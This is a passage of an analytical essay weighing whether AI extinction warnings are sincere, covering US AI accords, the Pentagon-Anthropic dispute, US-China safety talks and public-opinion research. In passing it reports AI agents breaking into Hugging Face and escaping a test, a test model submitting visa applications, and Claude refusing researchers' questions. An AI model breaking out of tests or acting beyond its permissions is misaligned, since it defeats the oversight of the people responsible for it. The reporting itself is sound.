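Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and to make sure that they do not hack into other systems unintentionally. An internal team and then an outside auditor check whether these controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set up a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day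 of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce its measures for now, though the companies may later help turn them into law.

These controls were a response to the risks of hacking and weapons. Trump could sign the accord and still call an AI takeover a hoax without contradicting himself, because a model can break into a company's servers without taking over the world. But the accord also includes a request that companies monitor their models' alignment, and a failure of alignment is what Amodei and Coxon fear.

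The government gained little from the accord. Amodei had promised more than two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators, and Altman had promised to match him. The companies gained more, because a president who had just boasted of criminal powers over them agreed to let them supervise themselves.

Under the accord, the companies and the auditors they hire are responsible for testing. Separately, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024, under Biden, to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before release. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also justified the renamed centre's testing on national security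 grounds.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should do about them.

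In the announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump tasked the Force with keeping America ahead of the world. Clayton explained that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of the country's adversaries. The main reason was therefore rivalry with other countries, though Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* notes that Clayton must also prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence).

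The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders had warned AI companies that week not to delay reporting incidents. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Force also decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is close to the danger Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

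On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Justice Department announced its own task force to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

On 3 December officials and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. They only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that second date. Officials also repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials trying to frighten the public into granting them powers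 would be unlikely to offer that reassurance.

Putting the head of the intelligence services in charge of AI policy looks like securitization. But the threat officials described was to America's lead over its rivals, and so far they have asked the industry mostly for reports and promises.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials pressed Anthropic much harder than they pressed other AI companies. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for most purposes but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

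According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from an appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Claude.

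The Pentagon threatened Anthropic before finding that the company posed a danger. The Daily Beast's *Rattled Pentagon Goon Melts Down on X After Snub by AI Company*, citing Axios, reported that the Pentagon had warned it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if there was no deal by Friday evening. It had also reportedly threatened to cancel a $200 million contract. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the label by signing, so this is a documented case of officials using a claim of danger as leverage.

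The government argues that the refusal was itself the danger. Michael said on the All-In podcast in March that he needed AI for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, and described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as wanting a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government produced evidence in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. If Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unreliable, dropping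 them would have removed the risk, and it was reasonable to offer the company that choice.

This answer does not fit officials' further argument that Anthropic could manipulate its software, since signing a contract would not have changed who trains Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The department also kept using the product for up to six months, including in the war with Iran, which is odd if it was so risky. Officials could reply that removing it at once, during the war, would have been riskier.

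Hegseth had relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person" and that the majority did not think it required hostile intent. The majority found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but called the error harmless. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too. Anthropic has challenged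 the decision. For now, the California injunction stands but the second designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

The appeals court also held that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its advocacy of AI safety. The California court had found that officials punished the company for its speech, and the appeals ruling clears them of that. But it comes close to describing the order as leverage, even if lawful.

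The claim against Anthropic is very different from an extinction warning. People who warn of extinction fear that nobody will be able to control an AI system, whereas the Pentagon feared that Anthropic had too much control over one. The government also directed its claim at a single company and could point to particular refusals, which a court could examine. The case shows that officials will cite a danger to get their way in a negotiation. It does not show that any official has cited the risk of extinction for this purpose, or that Hegseth did not believe what he said about Claude.

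The summer export controls are harder to classify. In June, Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to switch off its best models for nearly three weeks. American law allows such controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so even an official who feared extinction would have had to cite one of those reasons. The restrictions may have ended within weeks because the company fixed a problem or because it gave in to a demand, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

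By early September, Lutnick was saying that Anthropic had made up with the government after a minor disturbance. Wallstreetcn reported that Michael was glad to hear it but still considered the company a supply-chain risk. He said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A week or so earlier, the California court had found that Hegseth's department broke the law in how it treated an American supplier. That finding is in tension with Michael's confidence that markets and cooperation would handle AI's dangers.

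### What the accusers stand to gain

The five tests apply equally to people who say others invented or exaggerated the danger. The best evidence against them would be a private admission that the danger is real, but nobody has published one from Trump, Sacks or Huang.

In February 2024, before he had an AI boom to defend, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", though his example was a fake video of himself endorsing a product. By September 2026, AI construction had accounted for a large share of the economic growth in his second term, and share prices slipped on the morning of his posts at the prospect of slower building. "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" he wrote. His opinion changed as his interests did, which is grounds for suspicion. But a machine takeover is a different danger from fake endorsements, and he may never have believed in it.

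Trump's stance on AI hurt him politically. Before the midterms, the AP described AI as a liability for him, because many voters opposed new data centres and worried about their jobs. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Many other things influenced that election, but a politician who thought only of votes would probably have been more sympathetic to the warnings. This is some evidence that Trump meant what he said.

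On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications as far as the law permits. Researchers usually reserve that term for the kind of system that people who warn of extinction fear. Requiring civil servants to apply it to existing software makes it hard for the administration to accuse companies of exaggerating the power of AI.

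The president's allies also have a great deal of money at stake:

- **Sacks** had 708 technology investments when the New York Times counted them in November 2025, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had White House ethics waivers that let him advise on AI anyway, and he denied having a conflict of interest.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** manages more than $45 billion and has invested in many AI startups that strict rules could hurt. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be a managing partner there.
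- **Nvidia** gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres, so a slower pace would probably mean fewer orders for its chips. On 14 September Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a technology conference, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

Nvidia would lose from almost any rule that slowed the building of data centres, so its interests are simpler than those of Anthropic, which gains from some rules and loses from others. But, as with Amodei, Huang's financial interests are weak evidence about what he believes.

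Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, wrote in a statement quoted by TechRadar that people can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself, but should take its leaders seriously when they call their technology dangerous. She accused people who want fewer rules of scare tactics, telling TechRadar by email that lobbyists had used China as a "boogeyman" for more than a decade to avoid regulation.

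Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These opening sums are only part of the spending, but they suggest that a politician seeking the AI industry's money would have done better to play down the danger.

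Brockman's contribution is also evidence against a single industry plan to frighten the public into supporting regulation, because it helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who was trying to regulate companies like OpenAI.

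## The United States and China: safety talks and bargaining

On 14 September 2026, the day Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also criticized Amodei. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Some Americans suspect that Chinese officials talk about safety as a tactic to get American chips.

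### What each side suspects

Guo's remark about fearmongering did not dismiss extinction risk, and the threat he had in mind was quite possibly China. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he spoke after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development, and after Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, in the state newspaper Global Times, translates "fearmongering" as "spreading threat narratives". Guo did not say that AI was harmless, and ten days later President Xi Jinping told Trump that it must stay under human control.

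A Global Times editorial the day before addressed motive more directly, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. On the day Amodei published the essay, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

The editorial was partly right about what Amodei wrote. He said that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he asked the US government to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic benefits from those restrictions because it competes with Chinese companies that often charge less. But Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, which pure containment would not need.

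The essay is poor evidence that Americans invented the danger to hold China back. The US government imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement. It justified them by citing China's weapons programmes and military modernisation, so officials who wanted to contain China did not have to say that AI could kill everyone.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, gave the clearest American version of the suspicion in May. It wrote that the Chinese delegates at the first AI talks, in 2024, "were motivated to lift export controls", and it urged the United States to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments.

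A cruder suspicion is that Beijing encourages fear of AI to slow American companies down. Trump came close to saying this when he wrote that the conspiracy against AI pleased only China. The events of September count against it. The heads of three American developers had just called for a slower pace, and Guo scolded them, whereas a government that wanted a slowdown would have praised them. Perhaps he objected only to the chip controls that came with Amodei's proposal, but he still did not welcome the slowdown, which he could easily have done.

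### Four rounds of talks

| Talks | What they said about catastrophic risk | What each side wanted | What each side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Americans raised extreme risks; Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as theoretical | US: a technical discussion. China: an end to chip controls | Nothing beyond attending |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US: wider nuclear talks. China: stable relations | The same statement of principle |
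| Washington, September 2026 | Officials discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks | US: a way to report incidents. China: more dialogue and joint action against misuse | A promise to set up a channel and keep talking |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi again called for human control | US: an exchange of testing methods. China: no further chip restrictions | An unwritten understanding about military AI |

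Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Afterwards the White House called the exchange on managing AI's risks constructive, and said its delegates had also raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegates had objected sternly to American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office.

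*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a less polite account from four people who attended, who recalled that the Chinese delegates had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. This matters for the first of the five tests, because the Chinese government's public position was different. In October 2023 Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that AI should always remain under human control. If the four attendees are right, some Chinese officials were less worried in private than their government sounded in public. None of the British or American cases has as direct a sign of private disbelief.

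The delegates' attitude is still only a sign, because they were diplomats who may have known little about the subject or had orders to concentrate on chips. It also contradicts the theory that they used safety to bargain for chips, since negotiators offering safety commitments should make the danger sound serious to win larger concessions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests another reason for China to attend. Chinese officials seem to have treated the talks, like earlier talks on climate change, as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas the Americans saw them as a way to manage the technology's risks.

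In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to this. The United States had already committed itself to that policy in 2022, and China had announced no plan to let a machine launch missiles. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. Washington had pressed Beijing for months to discuss nuclear arms more broadly, without success.

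### AI joins the trade talks

At their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue, as Guo confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported in July that the Chinese side wanted technical engagement instead of political talks. This was nearly the opposite of what the Americans had found in Geneva.

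UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the first session in September. The Chinese commerce ministry said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The same officials negotiate AI, tariffs and minerals, which gives some support to people who suspect a bargain. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the September package also included an agreement to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two governments were still working on American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

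The AI part of the package was small. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed how to communicate about uncontrolled AI agents and about cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the subject was no longer abstract. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the summit, in which Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

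The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents but left out most of the details needed to run it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

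The White House claimed that Xi had made one concession by agreeing to call the technology "super intelligence". But the next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an agreement on "artificial intelligence".

In a speech before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so Bessent's account is the only source for it. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, but in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist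 regulation".

The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place that day. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would give both sides something to check.

### Whether anyone traded chips for safety

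No public document shows the United States relaxing chip controls in exchange for a Chinese safety commitment. Carnegie says Washington rejected such a deal in 2024. On 2 December that year, sixteen days after the Lima statement, Biden's Commerce Department extended the controls to more chipmaking tools and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

American officials have been willing to bargain over chip controls, but they asked for minerals and money. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. That December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

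The best test is the autumn of 2026, when the safety talks and a new chip rule came within days of each other. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who ran the Treasury, was also the American in charge of the safety dialogue.

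Chinese officials protested and threatened countermeasures, but three days later Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If he had been raising safety only to win chips, this was a good moment to drop the subject or make cooperation conditional on getting them. He apparently did neither, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in the Chinese account of the meeting.

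The two presidents may still have reached a private understanding. The White House had not released its own account when CNA wrote, and the agreement on military AI shows that they discussed matters they left out of their public documents. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, suggests instead in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, AI safety is useful to him mainly as a way to keep the Americans negotiating.

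Xi could also hope for only modest gains in chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Trump suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were out of date, and did not mention any safety condition.

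### What Chinese leaders say at home

Chinese officials often describe the dangers of AI when speaking to foreigners. NewsInfo's *Машины думают быстрее людей* reports that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, spoke of "unpredictable risks" and then immediately offered more cooperation. Statements to a domestic audience are better evidence of what officials believe, because they are not meant to impress American negotiators.

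Xi has said similar things at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee had called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines and workplace accidents.

China's binding rules are less helpful as evidence of whether its officials believe the warnings, because officials who didn't think AI could cause extinction would want these rules too. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment. These rules burden Chinese developers, but they mostly protect the party from unwelcome speech.

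A technical guide issued by China's national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 is more revealing, because it was written for Chinese engineers and is unlikely to have been meant to frighten Americans. The committee told developers how to test for 31 kinds of risk, nearly all of them to do with content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. It also advised them to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. That September the committee published a framework that went further and raised the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans, but it released that document in English as well, so it may have been partly intended for foreign readers.

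Several senior Chinese scientists have endorsed extinction warnings. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the May 2023 statement. A year later, Zhang joined Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, in a *Science* article warning that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Xue Lan, who chairs a government committee of experts on AI governance, was also a co-author. These scientists were writing for an international audience, but they were not negotiating export licences.

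China's economic plans, however, call for rapid adoption of AI. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its leaders would be unlikely to spread the technology this quickly if they expected to lose control of it soon.

Chinese leaders probably believe that AI could escape human control, and see this as one of many dangers to public order and security. In public, Xi has asked for AI to stay under human control but has not claimed that it could kill everyone, so it is hard to accuse him of exaggerating the risk of extinction.

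### Why believers would still bargain

Both governments could sincerely believe that an agreement on AI would prevent a disaster and still quarrel over which of them should give up more to get it. Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding the disaster is worth 10 points to each, and that the agreement requires one government to give up 6 points and the other 2. The first would gain 4 points overall and the second 8, so each would prefer the second government's terms. A government that rejects the worse terms gets 8 points if its rival accepts them and nothing if the talks collapse. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if the rival is more than 50% likely to give in.

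If the disaster were ten times worse, so that avoiding it was worth 100 points, and the burdens of each set of terms stayed the same, the worse terms would yield 94 points and the better terms 98. A government should then hold out only if it is about 96% sure that its rival will give in. A government that believes in the danger may still haggle, but the worse it thinks the danger is, the less sense it makes to risk the agreement for better terms.

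American and Soviet leaders bargained over nuclear weapons although both feared nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they set up a hotline in under a year because it did not require either side to give up any missiles. Agreeing on limits to the weapons took a decade. Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe, and the 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile.

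Trading chips for a Chinese promise on safety would be even harder. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a developer is training inside a data centre, and Chinese companies would keep the chips even if their government broke its promise. An American official who fears extinction can therefore reasonably refuse the trade, while a Chinese official with the same fear might refuse to slow down while China is behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

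An incident channel is more like the hotline, since it costs almost nothing and gives neither country an advantage. More than seven weeks after announcing it, the two governments had not said who would answer a call. The delay does not suggest much fear on either side, although agreement on the hotline took nearly eight months, even after a crisis that had frightened everyone.

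## What surveys, experiments and text analyses show

Unlike the American and Chinese negotiators, who had to persuade only each other, most people accused of using extinction as a tactic were addressing a wider public. Their accusers assume that frightening the public works, either by making people stop worrying about present harms or by making them support whatever the speaker wants. Researchers have tested both ideas, and the results mostly count against them.

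### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Swoboda and colleagues had little evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

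One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

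| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
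| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% cut-off by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

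The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it slightly. The second study found a fall of 0.42, which only just missed the cut-off, but the third did not reproduce it. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. However, it included no British participants, so it cannot rule out a fall in Britain.

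The experiments have two larger limits. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the public has seen such coverage for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but a minister planning a summit has to leave some off the agenda. The organisations that wrote to Sunak before Bletchley were complaining about an agenda, which these experiments did not test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also qualified the finding, telling the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

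If a company warned of human extinction to make people forget about bias or job losses, the tactic would probably fail with the public, though it might work on a small number of officials.

### Which warnings move voters

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Unlike in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, respondents had to choose between messages.

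Of the themes tested, jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Ng attributes a similar result to an unnamed British group, but he mentions warnings about the environment, which this test did not include.

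A message that ranks last may still have an effect, since the ranking shows only that people found the others more compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and clumsy wording could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. Even the winning theme, jobs, may be less useful than it looks, because people in focus groups who cared about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

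The people who ran the test work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI's risks, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe AI could cause human extinction, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Yet when they choose words for their effect on the public, they play extinction down, advising campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships. They then want campaigners to turn the public pressure into compulsory testing, audits and liability, which would also guard against catastrophe.

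The test, like the study Ng cites, is evidence against the idea that politicians warn of extinction to win votes. It does not show whether executives use such warnings to impress investors, senators or recruits, because it had no separate samples of these groups.

Many people tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity, but apparently they do not treat it as a political priority. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and they ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

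None of these polls asked whether AI companies exaggerate the danger. The closest question came from Seismic, which found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. But someone who distrusts a company may suspect it of either inventing a danger or hiding one.

All this research also predates the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to a lack of familiar examples, because people judge a danger by how easily they can think of a case. They ran their test before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was nothing like extinction, but it gave campaigners a real example of AI systems getting out of a test, and a message built on it might do better. The huge audience for Coxon's resignation suggests that it might, though views on X do not measure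 how many people were persuaded.

### Advocates who avoided the subject

Some campaigners were playing down extinction long before anyone ran this test. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares recalls "years watching friends and acquaintances in the policy space" raise problems such as ChatGPT-assisted bioterrorism. He says they chose these arguments strategically to avoid sounding alarmist, and that the arguments do not seem to have achieved anything that would prevent superintelligence. His account fits Clifford's advice to effective altruists in 2023 not to hype apocalyptic risks.

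Soares thinks it is dishonest to argue from a worry one considers secondary, and that people notice. The arguments won't quite fit together, and officials will conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. The remedies differ too, since a rule against chatbots helping terrorists would not stop a company from building a superintelligence. Soares also doubts there is time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to the one he fears.

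Soares also claims that speaking plainly works better. He says that at a dinner where guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, an elected official replied that he feared something much worse, a superintelligence that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years. Soares does not name the official. The story is weak evidence about how legislators in general respond, because officials who have dinner with Soares are probably more open to the subject than most, and he has a book and a strategy to defend.

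His description of his friends is more credible because it embarrasses his own side. If he is right, some advocates did mislead officials about their motives, but by understating the danger they believed in, not by exaggerating it. It is fair to call that dishonest, because an official who hears only about bioterrorism cannot judge whether the proposed law is really meant for something else.

Soares's advice contradicts that of Trippenbach's group, but both could be right, since he is describing private talks with officials and they tested messages on the public. Extinction might then be a good subject for a lobbyist but a poor one for a candidate. The accusation could still hold in a narrow form, in which lobbyists stress extinction in private because it gets officials to listen. This version accuses them of choosing what to emphasize, and it would also apply to Soares, whose sincerity few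 critics dispute. He notes with satisfaction that his approach "seems to be paying off more and more".

### How many researchers share the belief

Many AI researchers have no licence or share sale to gain from, so their opinions are a useful check on the executives'. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, so the alarm of September 2026 cannot have influenced them. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

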